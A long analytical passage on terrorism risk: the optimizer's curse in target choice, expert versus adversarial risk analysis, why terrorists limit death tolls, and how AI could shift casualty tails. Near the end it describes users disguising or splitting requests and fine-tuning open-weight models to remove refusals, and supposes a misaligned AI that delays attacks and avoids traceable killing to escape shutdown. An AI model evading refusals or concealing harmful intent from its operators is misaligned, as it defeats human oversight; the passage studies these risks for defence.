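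Later work also qualifies the claim that scale-free networks withstand random failure. *Network robustness and fragility* calculates that an Internet-like network can lose more than 80% of its nodes at random and still have one main connected cluster, but that cluster can contain a small share of the surviving nodes. *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures* finds that when each node in a similar network fails with probability 0.5, only about a quarter of the surviving nodes remain connected to the main cluster.

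The finding that such networks are vulnerable to targeted attack has held up better. Cohen, Erez and colleagues derived it mathematically in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, and a published *Comment* on their paper argued that they had seriously overestimated how much deliberate damage the networks could survive.

These experiments measure lost connections, which may or may not cause deaths. They also make the attacker's task easy, since the attacker has a complete map, can remove any node effortlessly, and faces no defender who repairs or protects the hubs. But they may understate the effect of choosing targets, because ranking nodes by their number of links is only a rule of thumb, and a better search could find a more damaging set. Even an attacker limited to two nodes on the Internet map would have about 19 million pairs to compare.

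### When the attacker has to guess

Suppose the damage from possible attacks follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The most damaging of 1,000 options is then on average 3.2 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the mean. An attacker planning something new has only estimates of the damage, though, and the option with the highest estimate does less damage than this on average, because that estimate is likely to be too high.

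The damage an attacker can expect from the chosen target depends on the correlation ρ between estimated and true damage, where 1 means perfect knowledge and 0 means none. If the target's estimate lies z standard deviations above the average estimate, its expected true damage lies ρ × z standard deviations above the average damage. With ρ = 0.5 and an estimate 3.2 standard deviations above average, the expected damage is 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6 standard deviations above average. An attacker with perfect knowledge would expect the same damage from choosing among a dozen options.

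The attacker will probably expect more damage than that. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even when no individual estimate is biased. Selection causes the bias because an option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, although the chosen option is worth zero.

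The gap shrinks when the options' true values are further apart. In Smith and Winkler's corrected simulation (2007), with true values spaced one standard error apart, the expected disappointment was 0.54 and the decision-maker picked the best option 73% of the time. With a spacing of three standard errors, the disappointment fell to 0.07 and the success rate rose to 98%. Their original paper had reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

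For the attacker with 1,000 options, the attack falls much further short of its estimated damage. If each estimate equals the true damage plus an independent error that averages zero, a correlation of 0.5 between estimated and true damage makes the estimates twice as spread out as the true damage. The highest estimate is then about 6.5 standard deviations of true damage above the mean, while the attack achieves about 1.6.

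Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as uncertain and combine it with what was known beforehand, which pulls it towards the average. In this example, that means dividing each estimate's distance from the mean by four, which reduces 6.5 to the correct 1.6. The correction doesn't change the attacker's choice if all the estimates are equally reliable, because their order stays the same, but it can if some options are less well understood. For example, an estimate of 5 for an untried method, with the errors just described, shrinks to 1.25. An estimate of 3 for a familiar method, with an error variance half that of the damage itself, shrinks only to 2, so the correction switches the attacker's preference from the untried method to the familiar one.

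Whether the overestimate matters depends on what the decision-maker needs. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, separates choosing the best option from estimating how good the chosen option is, and shows that the best correction depends on the objective. An attacker mainly needs to choose well. A forecaster who estimates the death toll of 1,000 scenarios and reports the highest is subject to the same optimizer's curse, but needs an accurate estimate and will overstate the worst case without a correction.

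Poor estimates reduce the damage an attacker can do much more when the tails are heavy. Suppose the natural logarithm of damage follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The best of 1,000 options then typically does e^(2 × 3.2), or about 600 times the damage of the median option. If the attacker's estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with the true log damage, the option it chooses typically does e^(2 × 1.6), or about 25 times the median damage. That is still much more than a random strike typically does, but only about 1/24 of what the attacker could do with perfect estimates.

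An AI attacker could improve on human ones by considering more options or by judging them better. In the bell-curve example, better judgement helps more. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the expected result from 1.6 to 2.9 standard deviations. Raising the number of options from 1,000 to a million, with the correlation still at 0.5, raises it only to 2.4. Good estimates are hardest to get for the largest attacks, because there are no past attacks of that size to learn from. An AI with great computing power would also lack this data, although simulation might make up for some of it.

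### What the record of attacks then measures

If attackers choose their targets, their past attacks are a biased sample of possible attacks. In the exponential example, suppose many attackers each pick the most damaging of their own 1,000 options. About 90% of their attacks would do between 5.8 and 9.9 units of damage, although 95% of the options would do less than 3. Someone who saw only the attacks would learn almost nothing about the typical option.

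In the Pareto case, the probability that the most damaging of N options exceeds a large x is about N × x^(−α). The factor N makes large attacks much more common, but the exponent is still α, so the effect of choice is hard to see in the record. Random strikes and perfectly chosen ones would have parallel tails on a log-log plot, even though the chosen attacks would typically be about 100 times the minimum when N = 1,000 and α = 1.5. Wars and earthquakes could therefore have similar exponents even if choice had greatly increased the deaths in war.

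In both examples, every attacker has a fresh set of options. In practice, attackers may have much the same list of targets. If they also had the same abilities and information, they would all choose the same attack, and the record would have no spread. So the spread would have to come from differences among the attackers.

Suppose each attacker picks the most damaging attack it can carry out, and options exist at every level of damage. Each attack is then as large as the attacker's abilities allow. Clauset and colleagues' tail exponent of 1.38 for terrorism would mean that attackers able to kill ten times as many people are 24 times rarer. The exponent would describe the abilities of past terrorists, and we couldn't infer from it how much damage other attacks could do. An attacker with abilities beyond theirs could do far more damage than any attack on record. This assumption is extreme,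 since many attackers don't want to kill as many people as possible, and the spread of death tolls then also reflects what they wanted.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an invented example of how the mix of attackers can mislead a defender. Elite and ordinary attackers use two methods, with these results:

| Attackers | Method 1: successes | Method 2: successes |
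|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Method 2 works about twice as well as method 1 for each group. In the bottom row's totals, method 1 looks four times as likely to succeed only because the elite attackers mostly used it. A defender who sees only those totals strengthens the defences against method 1. If the new defences push attackers towards method 2, the success rate within each group roughly doubles.

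The example doesn't explain why elite attackers mostly used the method that worked less often for them. Perhaps that method did more damage, or the other was seldom available. The defender needs to know how attackers choose, and can't learn that from the success rates alone.

### Whether probabilities suited to nature fit attackers

Risk analysts have argued over this problem since the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. The department used probabilistic risk analysis, a method that engineers had developed for systems such as nuclear reactors. It breaks an accident into steps and combines the probabilities of those steps. For terrorism, analysts often write

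Risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences

They call the three factors threat, vulnerability and consequence. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the assessment and advised the department to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe the defences and pursue their own objectives.

Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, argue for that advice on much the same grounds as Wiener's contrast between nature and an opponent. In their proposed model, the defender invests first, the attacker then chooses, and the defender responds. The model calculates the probability of each attack, whereas in the older method experts supply it at the start. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) adds that a thinking adversary makes the three factors depend on one another.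 A defender can't safely estimate each factor separately and multiply them, because a change in vulnerability may change the threat.

Brown and Cox show how this can lead to bad decisions even when the attacker knows nothing about the defender's analysis. In their example, an attacker can carry out one of two plans, A or B. Both sides know that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills 1 million people if the defender does nothing. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts either toll to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success, so B looks like the obvious choice, and under the standard analysis, the defender should protect against B.

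Now suppose that the attacker can investigate B before acting and find out for certain whether it would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker then uses it. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, and the attacker turns to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Protecting only against B saves

0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives

Protecting lightly against both saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives

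So the defender should split the budget, although B was the better plan on everything both sides knew at the start. If the attacker can investigate both plans, and prefers A when both would work, the case for splitting is stronger. The expected deaths in each case follow from the same numbers:

| What the attacker can investigate | No protection | Protect against B only | Protect lightly against both |
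|---|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| B only | 720,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans | 720,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Without protection, research raises the attacker's chance of success from 60% to 72%, the chance that at least one of the two plans works. This is the simplest case of the gain from choosing the best available option. An attack is least likely when the attacker can investigate both plans, because in 28% of cases it learns that neither would work and doesn't attack. Brown and Cox suggest that the defender's risk is therefore lowest in this case, but expected deaths are higher. With the best protection available, they rise from 60,000 when the attacker can investigate neither plan to 144,000 when it can investigate both.

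If the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the protection with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In the table, that is light protection against both plans, whose worst case is 144,000 expected deaths instead of 342,000. But if the attacker turns out to have no means of investigating, this choice leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than protecting against B.

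Brown and Cox also consider attackers who see the defender's analysis. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. The attacker therefore chooses the third, and the ranking is wrong because the attacker reacted to it. Another attacker might read the same list and carry out the attack at the top, which would make any ranking correct, including a random one.

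Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend the use of expert probabilities. They treat a probability as a degree of belief given what someone knows. An analyst can estimate the chance of an attack under present defences, then estimate it again if the defences change. In their example, analysts expected equipment that protects airliners from shoulder-fired missiles to deter such attacks, so they could lower the probability of one. They see "no fundamental difference" between this and conditioning a probability on facts about a natural hazard.

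They also argue that numbers prevent misunderstandings. In 1951 a US intelligence report called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department had understood the odds to be much lower. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Ezell and colleagues point out that the alternative, modelling an attacker who always makes the best choice, also has a weakness, because the modeller has to assume what the attacker wants and knows. In practice it is nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence or changed their plans because of it. Ezell and colleagues prefer to use several methods side by side, including models of the attacker's decisions, and to show decision-makers the original estimate next to any revised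 one.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Brown and Cox use probabilities throughout their example, and they accept that decision trees and game trees can represent what an attacker might learn. Ezell and colleagues accept that attackers adapt. Their reply works when an analyst can list the ways an attacker might respond and revise the probability of each. It doesn't address the case in the table, where the defences stay the same and the defender's mistake is to overlook what the attacker could find out. Adversarial risk analysis tries to combine the two approaches. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes it as a mix of game theory and risk analysis that drops the usual game-theoretic assumption that both sides share the same background knowledge.

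Neither side has a good record of forecasting the rarest attacks. Downes and Hobbs (2017) found that published estimates of the likelihood of a nuclear terrorist attack differ by up to a factor of a billion.

Both methods would be harder to apply to an AI attacker. Ezell and colleagues start from evidence about the motives, intentions and abilities of existing groups, and there may be very little such evidence for a new kind of attacker. The assumption that an attacker always takes its best option is doubtful for human groups but true of an optimizer by definition. Even then, an analyst can't use it to make a forecast without knowing what the system is optimizing for, which options it can identify, and how well it can evaluate them.

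## Why most human attackers have not sought the largest death toll

Most terrorists kill to get something else, such as publicity, concessions, recruits or revenge. Beyond some number, further deaths make most of these harder to get, because the group loses support and governments have a reason to destroy it. These consequences are one source of motivational restraint.

A simple model makes the mechanism clearer. Suppose that an attack with x deaths is worth

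V(x) = a ln(1 + x) − c x

to the group behind it. The first term is the attention the attack brings, which grows ever more slowly as the toll rises. The second is the support and safety the group loses, at a cost of c for each death. V is largest when x = a/c − 1. With a = 100 and c = 1, the group does best with 99 deaths, and above about 650 it would be better off not attacking at all. The ability to kill 10,000 people wouldn't change its choice. If the cost per death fell to 0.1, its preferred toll would rise to 999.

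Nobody has measured a or c for a real group, and revenge may not fit the formula. Someone seeking revenge might value every death equally, at r each, and would then kill as many people as possible if r is above c and nobody if r is below it. The toll of an attack also doesn't show whether the group was limited by its preferences or its abilities. A group that can kill only 20 people will kill 20 whether it would have preferred 99 or 10,000.

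### Jenkins's view and his revision of it

The best-known account of this restraint comes from Brian Jenkins, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. *High Technology Terrorism and Surrogate War* (Jenkins, 1975) traced modern terrorism to Mao Zedong's theory of guerrilla war, in which violence's effect on onlookers could matter as much as the physical damage. Terrorists take this idea to its extreme, choosing victims for the impression their deaths will make on an audience whose reaction may then put pressure on a government.

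Jenkins pointed out that terrorists already had the means to cause widespread casualties and had not used them, so something other than technical difficulty had to be holding them back. He thought that most terrorists had moral limits and were not wanton killers. He also saw practical reasons for restraint, since mass killing seldom advanced a group's aims, could provoke a backlash, and was dangerous for attackers who had to live among their victims. He did not expect these constraints to rule out a large attack by foreign terrorists or "local lunatics".

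He applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons in *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (1975). He argued that they attracted terrorists because the word "nuclear" produces fear, which a hoax could exploit without killing anyone. As Judith Miller quotes him in *Catastrophe Update*, terrorists "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (1976), he ranked detonating a nuclear bomb among the least likely terrorist threats.

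In *The Consequences of Nuclear Terrorism*, Jenkins (1979) added that a plan for mass murder could divide a group and lead a dissenting member to betray it. He also thought that threats on that scale were hard to use. Threatening to kill thousands of people to free a handful of prisoners seems out of proportion, and no government is likely to agree to abolish itself. Terrorists who hand over the weapon in return for a change of policy can no longer enforce the bargain, but if they keep it, the government has less reason to give in.

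In Jenkins's judgement, which he did not test, the groups with the money, expertise and command structure for a very large attack are also the ones most likely to weigh how it could hurt them politically. If he is right, restraint mainly prevents attacks at the far end of the casualty tail, and an equally capable attacker without that restraint would add the most attacks there.

By 2006 he had changed his mind about many terrorists, writing in *The New Age of Terrorism* that they now wanted "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". Long conflicts had brutalised the groups, and their more squeamish members had left. Terrorism had become so common that it took more deaths to make headlines. Ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism had also replaced political programmes that mass killing would have harmed.

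Jenkins supported this with the death tolls of the worst attacks, which he put in the tens in the 1970s, the hundreds in the 1980s and the thousands in 2001. The rise looks less steep in light of his earlier paper, which lists an explosion in Beirut that killed 121 people and a theatre fire in Iran that killed more than 400, both in 1978. He was unsure whether the explosion was an attack, and found the details of the fire unclear. The toll in New York in 2001 was less than seven times that of the fire. Clauset and Woodard found that one attack as large as New York's would not have been very surprising even if the distribution of attacks had stayed the same since 1968. The tolls of the worst attacks are therefore weak evidence that terrorists' aims had changed.

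Terrorists' statements and the attacks they did not carry out are better evidence, though mixed. Jenkins thought jihadists seemed ready to kill millions if necessary. Even so, they argued among themselves about whether Muslim casualties were acceptable and whether beheadings did their cause more harm than good. Some groups had owned accurate surface-to-air missiles for years without firing them at commercial aircraft outside conflict zones. An unused weapon is more informative than a low death toll because the group evidently had at least part of the ability to kill more people.

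### How many groups kill, and which

Asal and Rethemeyer (2008), in *Dilettantes, Ideologues, and the Weak*, examined 395 terrorist organizations that operated between 1998 and 2005 and found that only 39%, or about 154, had killed anyone. Leftist, anarchist and environmentalist groups were far less likely to kill than groups with religious ideologies. Larger organizations and those with more allies were more likely to kill.

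The 61% of groups that killed nobody include some that chose not to and some that tried and failed. Asal and Rethemeyer attribute some of the difference to ideology, some to capability, and some to what they call dilettantism, meaning that a group never took terrorism very seriously. Only the groups that could have killed and decided against it show motivational restraint. The figure also measures only whether a group killed anyone, so we can't infer from it how many of the other 39% would have stopped at ten deaths, or a thousand.

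In *The Nature of the Beast* (2008), a companion study of the number of people each group kills, Asal and Rethemeyer found that size, ideology, control of territory and connections to other groups were important predictors, but state sponsorship, the group's age and the characteristics of its host country were not. A large group can carry out more attacks, so it may kill more people in total without seeking more deaths in each attack. The effect of size therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Jenkins's idea that the most capable groups are the most careful.

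A group's goals may matter more than its broad ideology. Casualty rates differ widely among Islamist groups, and *Is Islamist Terrorism More Dangerous?* separates "strategic" groups, which operate much like secular movements for national liberation or regime change, from groups in the al-Qaeda network, which have abstract or universal aims. It finds that this distinction explains casualty rates better than Islamism as such. This fits Jenkins's mechanism, because a group fighting for a worldwide cause does not depend on a particular population in the way that a group hoping to govern a territory does.

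The same mechanism predicts deadlier attacks abroad than at home, since attackers don't have to live among foreign victims. Klein (2016) describes transnational attacks as less discriminating than domestic ones, and international attacks have a heavier casualty tail than terrorism as a whole. Restraint at home may explain this difference, but groups that can operate abroad may also be more capable, and databases may miss small international attacks.

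Competition between groups can instead push them toward deadlier attacks. In *Friends, Enemies, and Rivals*, Asal, Phillips and Rethemeyer studied 580 organizations between 1998 and 2007 and counted how many people each killed in a year. Groups with more allies killed more, and rivalries probably mattered even more. One explanation is outbidding, in which groups that want the same supporters use deadlier attacks to stand out. In the model above, outbidding raises the value of attention, a, and therefore the preferred death toll. Earlier studies of outbidding reached mixed results, and violent groups may also simply attract more rivals. But if the explanation is right, some audiences reward killing rather than restrain it.

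### People who wanted to destroy humanity or civilisation

A few groups and individuals have wanted to kill far more people than any terrorist has killed. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) review those who hoped to end humanity or bring down civilisation. They argue that among 8 billion people, at least a handful almost certainly want everyone dead, whether from despair, delusion or a private system of belief. But such an attack is much harder for one person than for a group. The members of a group generally have to share the motive, and few ideologies could persuade several people to help destroy the world.

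Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three beliefs that might lead attackers to seek the largest death toll. The first is that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it. Many people who hold versions of this belief only wait for the end, and the danger comes from those who think they must bring it about. The second is an extreme environmentalism that regards humans as a disease of the planet. The third is strong negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters above all else, which could seem to justify ending all life. The philosopher R. N. Smart described a "benevolent world-exploder" of this kind in 1958. No violent group is known to have adopted strong negative utilitarianism.

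The table sorts their main examples by aim and by the kind of evidence behind each.

| Group or person | Aim | Intended survivors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | An apocalyptic war | Yes, including its leader | Weapons programmes and attacks |
| R.I.S.E. (Chicago, 1970s) | To kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth | A small group of revolutionaries | A plot |
| Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber" | To destroy industrial civilisation | Yes | Bombings and writings |
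| Pentti Linkola, a Finnish activist | The death of millions | Yes | Public remarks |
| Gaia Liberation Front | To remove humans from the planet | None | A manifesto |
| A contributor to *Earth First! Journal* (1989) | A virus that would eliminate humans | None | A magazine notice |

Those who did more than talk all wanted some people to survive. Sources disagree about the aim even of Aum, the best-documented case. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that the cult sought biological weapons to cause extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman say that its leader, Shoko Asahara, turned to violence after the cult failed to win seats in the Japanese parliament, hoping to set off the apocalypse and emerge from it as a new Christ. In their shorter article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, they describe this apocalypse as a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Such a war would have killed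 an enormous number of people, but Asahara would have needed some to survive as his followers. The cult's technical failures kept the actual death toll low, and its members showed little of the restraint that Jenkins described.

R.I.S.E. planned to repopulate the Earth, which would have limited its choice of method. As Kallenborn and Ackerman point out, a group with that plan can't leave the planet uninhabitable. This limit would not protect the billions of people outside the group, but it might still prevent extinction.

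The evidence is weakest for those who wanted no survivors. The Gaia Liberation Front subtitled its manifesto *A Modest Proposal*, the title of Jonathan Swift's satire about eating children, so the group may not have meant it literally. The magazine notice uses an obscene Latin name for the human species and may also have been a provocation. Believing that the world will soon end is also poor evidence of a wish to kill. Kallenborn and Ackerman list Heaven's Gate alongside Aum, but the members of Heaven's Gate, an American group that expected extraterrestrials to save them, killed only themselves.

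Nobody has counted such groups systematically, but even ten would make up less than 0.4% of the nearly 2,600 organizations in the catalogue that Asal and colleagues used. We can infer little from that fraction about lone individuals, who may never publish a manifesto, join an organization or come to researchers' notice. It also doesn't measure the risk, since one such group with enough ability could kill more people than all the others together.

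### A human attacker with an AI tool

In the model, a group that wants to kill 99 people but can kill only 20 might use AI to reach 99. It would then stop, because AI would not have changed its motives. Attackers who want as many deaths as possible have no such limit. A better tool would therefore add to the far end of the casualty tail mainly through the few attackers who already resemble Aum, and past attacks provide very little information about them.

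AI could also weaken the restraint of needing accomplices, without changing anyone's motives. Attackers who need accomplices have to find people who will agree to the plan and keep it secret, and both are harder when the plan is mass murder. If an AI system could do the accomplices' work, a lone attacker wouldn't have to persuade anyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman's distinction between individuals and groups would then be less reassuring, because it depends on the difficulty of acting alone.

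A language model trained to refuse harmful requests partly replaces the reluctant human accomplice. After training the model to predict text, developers train it on sample requests, including dangerous ones, rewarding responses that decline to help with serious harm and penalising those that assist. The model then tends to refuse similar requests from any user, including attackers whom neither conscience nor fear of backlash would restrain.

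Unlike an accomplice, however, who may know the whole plan, a model may be given only one harmless-looking part of it, because users can disguise their purpose or divide a task into pieces. A model that refused everything connected with a dangerous subject would also turn away doctors, researchers and people who defend computer systems. Companies that run models on their own computers can also look for suspicious patterns across many requests, close accounts, and retrain a model after someone finds a way around its refusals.

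Open-weight models don't have these added protections once someone runs them privately. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy. Further training on a fairly small set of examples can remove most refusals without much loss of ability. The developer can't see this or recall the copies. Refusal in closed models therefore holds back a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model has it, though the delay gives defenders time to prepare.

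Kallenborn and Ackerman expect safety standards to do little against terrorists, who can ignore them. They are right about someone who trains a model or strips the refusals from an open one. But an attacker who depends on a company's model has to find a way past its refusals, so they limit what that attacker is able to do.

### AI systems with goals of their own

An AI with damage as its goal would have almost none of a terrorist's reasons to limit the death toll. It would have no supporters to alienate or recruits to win, and it wouldn't need publicity. The threat of reprisal would matter only if being shut down prevented it from doing more damage. If it counted every death as a gain, it would try to kill as many people as possible.

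Such a system might still delay an attack. Suppose it could do one unit of damage today, after which its operators would shut it down, or wait a year and do two. If the chance that they discover and stop it during the year is p, waiting gives an expected 2(1 − p) units, which is more than one whenever p is below one half. A terrorist group that fears losing support may never carry out its largest attack, but this system would only postpone it. A quiet period would therefore be poor evidence that the system was harmless.

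A person could deliberately create an optimizing adversary. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that a terrorist could develop a highly capable AI without any safeguards. If human attackers gave a destructive goal to an autonomous system they could not stop, the attack could continue even if they lost their nerve, argued or changed their plans partway through. Any of these could still disrupt the attack if the AI acted under close human direction.

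A misaligned AI that harms people on the way to another goal is harder to assess. If it is indifferent to people, it would avoid killing them only when their deaths would interfere with its goal, which they often might. Conspicuous killing would lead people to look for the cause and shut the AI down. The AI may also depend on human workers to supply electricity, repair machines and make computer chips. Killing those workers would then be as self-defeating as a terrorist group's attack on its own supporters.

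The same reasoning can favour killing. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent AI with even a trivial goal could have reasons to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats. People might be threats, and their bodies contain usable material. An indifferent optimizer's treatment of people would therefore depend on how useful or dangerous they were to it at the time. A terrorist group that wants to govern a population needs that population, but an AI would need human labour less as machines took over the work. Fear of detection would give the system a reason to prevent only those deaths that someone might trace to it.

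Training could still leave a misaligned AI with a strong aversion to killing, and that aversion could persist even when the AI no longer needed secrecy or human labour. But developers who had failed to give the system the goals they intended could not assume that this part of its training had worked.

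## How limited ability has held down the toll of human attacks

An attack kills as many people as the attacker wants to kill (W) or is able to kill (the capability limit, C), whichever number is smaller, so the death toll is min(W, C). This model leaves out luck and the work of defenders, but it shows how far AI could change the casualty tail without changing anyone's motives.

### The smaller of two limits

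For an attack to kill more than x people, W and C must both be above x. Suppose that they are independent, so that an attacker's wishes give no clue to the attacker's abilities. Suppose also that each follows a power law with a tail exponent of 0.7, and count x in multiples of the death toll at which the tail begins. The probabilities multiply, so the exponents add:

P(deaths > x) = x^(−0.7) × x^(−0.7) = x^(−1.4)

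The sum is close to the 1.38 that Clauset and colleagues estimated for terrorist attacks. The two values of 0.7 are only illustrative, because nobody has measured either exponent.

With α = 1.4, an event in the tail has a 0.006% chance of reaching 1,000 times the threshold. If a new technology let every attacker kill as many people as they wanted to, C would no longer matter, the exponent would fall to 0.7, and the chance would rise to 0.8%. Events of that size would become about 126 times more common, even though nobody wanted to kill more people than before.

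The size of the jump depends on how the total of 1.4 is split between the two limits, and many different splits would produce exactly the same record of deaths.

| Exponent of W (wishes) | Exponent of C (ability) | Attacks limited by ability | Chance of 1,000 times the threshold | Same chance without the capability limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 86% | 0.006% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 50% | 0.006% | 0.8% |
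| 1.2 | 0.2 | 14% | 0.006% | 0.025% |

The forecasts in the last column differ by a factor of 1,000, but all three rows would fit the casualty data equally well, however much data we had. We also can't tell from the data whether W and C are independent. If every attacker could kill exactly as many people as they wanted to, W and C would both have an exponent of 1.4, and removing the capability limit would change nothing.

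If a is the exponent of W and b the exponent of C, ability limits the toll in a fraction b/(a + b) of attacks, whatever their size. Investigators could therefore estimate the split between a and b if they knew how many attackers in a representative sample had wanted to kill more people. Trials, interviews and captured plans sometimes provide this information, but mostly for famous cases.

People read the same short record in opposite ways. Jenkins inferred restraint from the fact that terrorists did not use some weapons they owned. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the small toll of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits and argues that many people would cause a catastrophe if they had the means. The post describes its estimates as based on "vibes and heuristics".

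Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a tail exponent of 0.5 for chemical and biological attacks. In the model, the two exponents add up to the total, so neither can be above 0.5 for those attackers. Either people who choose such weapons want to kill more than other terrorists do, or the few attacks behind the estimate are misleading.

AI is unlikely to abolish the capability limit, and the effect of weakening it depends on which attackers become more capable. In the example with two exponents of 0.7, if every attacker could kill ten times as many people, very large attacks would become 10^0.7, or about five times, more common, but the exponent would still be 1.4. If AI instead raised the weakest attackers to a fixed level, just over 100 times the threshold, and did not help those already above it, the chance of an event 100 times the threshold would rise from 0.16% to 4%. The chance of an event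 1,000 times the threshold would stay at 0.006%. Spreading existing skills therefore affects a different part of the tail from extending what the most skilled attackers can do.

An AI whose goal was damage would have no preferred toll below the maximum, so W would drop out of the model. The AI's capability limit would then set the toll, and the human record has no data on that limit.

### Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons

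Aum Shinrikyo is one of the few cases that show the capability limit, because the cult tried repeatedly to kill people with biological weapons and failed. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its programme the most extensive known programme run by a non-state group. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* recounts the main attempts. The cult set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and sprayed a toxin from trucks near the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace and American bases. The toxin was so crudely made that it was harmless, and nobody noticed the spraying. In 1993 the cult released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained of the smell, but no people were hurt.

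Lack of money did not hold Aum back. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites an estimate that Aum spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, from a fortune of at least $500 million. Estimates for two state biological weapons programmes are similar, at $30 million for South Africa and $80 million for Iraq. Aum spent nearly seventy times the roughly $900,000 that al-Qaeda spent on the September 11 plot, but its worst attack killed 14 people, including one who died in 2020.

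Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a team that interviewed key members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult, some of them on death row. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, this work shed new light on the cult's biological programme, which researchers had neglected in favour of its chemical attacks. At the launch of the team's report, Danzig said that biological work requires a "hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas a trained person making chemical weapons can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The report's second edition, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), concentrates on the difficulties the cult had in producing its weapons.

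The skill that Danzig described is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and struggle to write down. A group can buy equipment and download papers without acquiring it.

Poor organisation can also limit what attackers achieve. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* examines the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes alongside Aum's. According to a review on Eukaryote Writes Blog, the book attributes their failures to poor incentives, teams that did not learn from one another, and poor coordination between stages of work. Secrecy presumably worsens these problems, because members who can't talk freely about their work can't correct one another's mistakes.

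Bleek concludes that Aum's failures did not dissuade the cult, which is strong evidence that limited ability, not lack of desire, kept the toll of its biological attacks at zero. In the model's terms, these attacks belong to the group limited by C, but we can't tell from one cult how large that group is.

A language model could give attackers written instructions and advice on what went wrong, but Aum seems to have mainly lacked practical skill, which is harder to convey in text. AI might help more with the organisational problem by letting a few people do work that would otherwise need several teams.

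### How the number of steps decides who is dangerous

Thousands of people have a little ability for every one who has a lot. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked which group is the likelier source of a biological attack. They describe an attack as a chain of N steps from intention to release, and the attacker must succeed at every step. Each attacker has some amount of power, x, which stands for skill and resources, and the number of attackers falls as a power law as x rises. The chance of success at a single step follows an S-shaped curve:

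p(x) = ½ + ½ tanh(g(x − x₀))

The function tanh runs from −1 to 1. An attacker whose power equals the step's difficulty, x₀, therefore has an even chance of completing it. The chance approaches 0 for much weaker attackers and 1 for much stronger ones, and g sets how sharply the curve rises. If the N steps are equally hard and independent, the chance of completing the whole chain is p(x)^N.

A simpler version with invented numbers shows how N affects the answer. Suppose 10,000 weak attackers each succeed at a step 10% of the time, and 10 strong ones succeed 90% of the time. If everyone tries once, the expected numbers of completed attacks are:

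| Steps | By weak attackers | By strong attackers | Share by weak attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 | 99% |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 | 93% |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 | 58% |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 2% |

With five steps, nearly all the danger comes from the ten strong attackers. Removing two steps makes the weak attackers the more likely source, and removing three raises the total number of completed attacks eighteenfold. Using their full model, Sandberg and Nelson would likewise expect a powerful attacker to be behind an attack, but they find that weak attackers can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

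AI could shorten the chain by doing a step for the attacker or improve the odds at each step. In the five-step example, doubling a weak attacker's chance at every step from 10% to 20% multiplies the number of completed attacks by 2^5, or 32, while doubling it at only one step doubles the number.

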